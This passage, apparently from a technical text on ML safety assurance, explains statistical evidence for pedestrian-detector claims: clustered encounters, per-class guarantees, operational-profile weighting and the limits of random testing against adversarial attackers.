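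Extra training runs do not add test images. Three models tested on the same 300 people still provide evidence about only 300 people. *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026) avoids a significance test across its training runs because the same patient events recur in each run, so treating them as independent would overstate the evidence.

### Encounters instead of video frames

A camera that films a pedestrian for two seconds at 10 images a second produces 20 images. Because misses in consecutive images tend to go together, these provide much less evidence than images of 20 different pedestrians. Hong, Lim and Bae (2026), in *Beyond Point Estimates*, show that treating such images as independent makes the margin of error too small. Their method groups the images into clusters, here one for each encounter with a pedestrian, and estimates the error from the variation between clusters. For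 recall, the standard error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sqrt{\sum_i \big(S_i - m_i\hat R\big)^2}$$

where N is the total number of images, R̂ is the observed recall, and encounter i has m_i images, of which the detector gets S_i right.

Suppose a test has 50 encounters of 20 images each, and the detector finds the person in every image of 45 encounters and in no image of the other 5. Recall is 90%. Treating the 1,000 images as independent gives a margin of ±1.9 points, while the formula above gives ±8.3, the same as for 50 independent images. The formula is an approximation and works best with many clusters.

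A simpler approach is to decide in advance what counts as a successful encounter, such as finding the person in at least 6 of 12 images, and then apply the exact binomial bound to encounters. The braking claim allowed the car to fail in 2 of 10,000 encounters. To support that at 95% confidence, the team would need about 15,000 independent encounters with no failures, which would take 1,250 hours of recording at twelve encounters an hour.

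Separate encounters may not be independent either, so for a claim about people in general, the team should count people rather than encounters. If 50 volunteers each cross the road 20 times, the test has 1,000 encounters but only 50 people and 50 sets of clothes. SMIRK's test set is an extreme case, with more than 200,000 images of pedestrians but only three simulated people.

### Attempts to guarantee every class

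Recent studies confirm that guarantees for individual classes usually fail for lack of data. *Cross-Domain Uncertainty Quantification for Selective Prediction* (2026) examines models that sort users' requests by intent and decline to answer when unsure. The target was an error rate of at most 10% in each class, at 90% confidence. On one dataset, only the largest class, with 167 examples, met the target, and the model then answered only 61% of the requests in that class. On another dataset, no class met the target because the largest had only 16 examples. The paper estimates that a per-class guarantee needs at least about 120 examples per class. When classes have fewer, it recommends an overall guarantee, with separate monitoring of each class.

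*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* shows the risk of relying on an overall guarantee. The overall error rate was about 3%, within the 5% limit. Among alarms without a usable pulse signal, it was 16 out of 213, or 7.5%, about 2.6 times the rate for alarms with complete signals. The guarantee still held because it covered only the average. One option the paper suggests is never to silence alarms in that small group, which requires a policy decision but no more data.

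Small groups also tend to produce the most alarming figures. *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity* (2026) compared two medical models across subgroups of patients. Only 57 of the 156 subgroups it assessed had enough data, and the largest observed difference was in a subgroup with a very uncertain estimate. *meval* (2025), a software toolbox for such comparisons, lets users exclude groups below a minimum size. This keeps chance results out of the report but can also remove the group most at risk. A safety case that leaves out a group should list that group as untested.

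A test set can include many examples of a class that is rare on the road. A claim about recall concerns only people who are present, so the team can film wheelchair users until it has enough examples. The footage must still have a realistic mix of people, distances and lighting within the class.

### Weighting by expected use

Test sets built in this way don't match the mix of conditions in normal driving. Engineers correct for this with an *operational profile*, which states how often the system will meet each kind of input. Suppose half the pedestrians in a test are in daylight and half are in the dark, and the detector misses 2% of those in daylight and 10% of those in the dark. The miss rate in the test is 6%. If 90% of the pedestrians the car will meet are in daylight, the expected miss rate on the road is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 10%, or 2.8%.

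Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended this idea to include small variations around each image. Their method has four steps:

1. Divide the possible inputs into small cells, each so small that all its images should have the same label.
2. Estimate from data on normal use how likely the next input is to fall in each cell.
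3. Try random variations within a cell and count how many the model misclassifies.
4. Add up the error rates of the cells, each weighted by its probability:

$$\lambda = \sum_i \mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Here λ_i is the error rate in cell i, Op_i is the probability that an input falls in that cell, and λ is the probability that the model misclassifies the next input. Photographs have too many possible cells to test them all, so Dong and colleagues tested a random sample of cells around known images.

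The method combines clean accuracy and robustness into a single figure, λ, which adversarial training can improve or worsen. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the clean test error from 8.5% to 16.3%, but λ fell, which is an improvement, because the model was much more robust to small variations. For a ground robot that recognised traffic signs, adversarial training lowered the detector's mean average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that such a large drop could make the robot less reliable overall.

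Some of the assumptions are hard to check. The data have to represent future use, but developers often balance their datasets on purpose. Dong and colleagues also assume that all variations within a cell are equally likely, which may not be true of changes in light or weather. And λ is an average, so like overall accuracy it can hide poor performance in some conditions. In the daylight example, the detector will miss an estimated 2.8% of people overall, but 10% of those walking at night. A team that calculates λ for the errors that contribute to one hazard should still report the miss rate for each important condition.

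### Attackers do not sample at random

An operational profile describes inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker searches for inputs that make the model fail. If one variation in a million within a cell fools the model, that cell's λ_i is 0.000001, and random testing will almost certainly find nothing. An attack that follows the model's gradients may find that variation in a few steps. The attacker can also choose the cell, so the relevant figure is the error rate in the worst cell the attacker can reach, whatever that cell's weight in normal use.

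A team can still use binomial bounds for recall under attack, provided it states the attack. If that attack hides none of 299 randomly chosen pedestrians, the team can claim at 95% confidence that the attack would hide at most 1% of similar pedestrians. The bound does not cover a better attack, however many images the team tests. For balance adversarial training, the published worst-class accuracy is about 12 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD. Sampling error on 1,000 images is about 3 points, so it cannot explain that difference. However, different researchers trained the two networks, so the change of attack may not explain all of it either.

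An attacker also benefits from repeated attempts. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who can try 299 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A recall of 99% under attack may therefore give little protection if the attacker can fail repeatedly without consequence. A mathematical proof that no permitted perturbation changes the model's answer removes this problem for the images it covers, but the team still has to estimate from a sample what fraction of pedestrians on the road would have such a proof.
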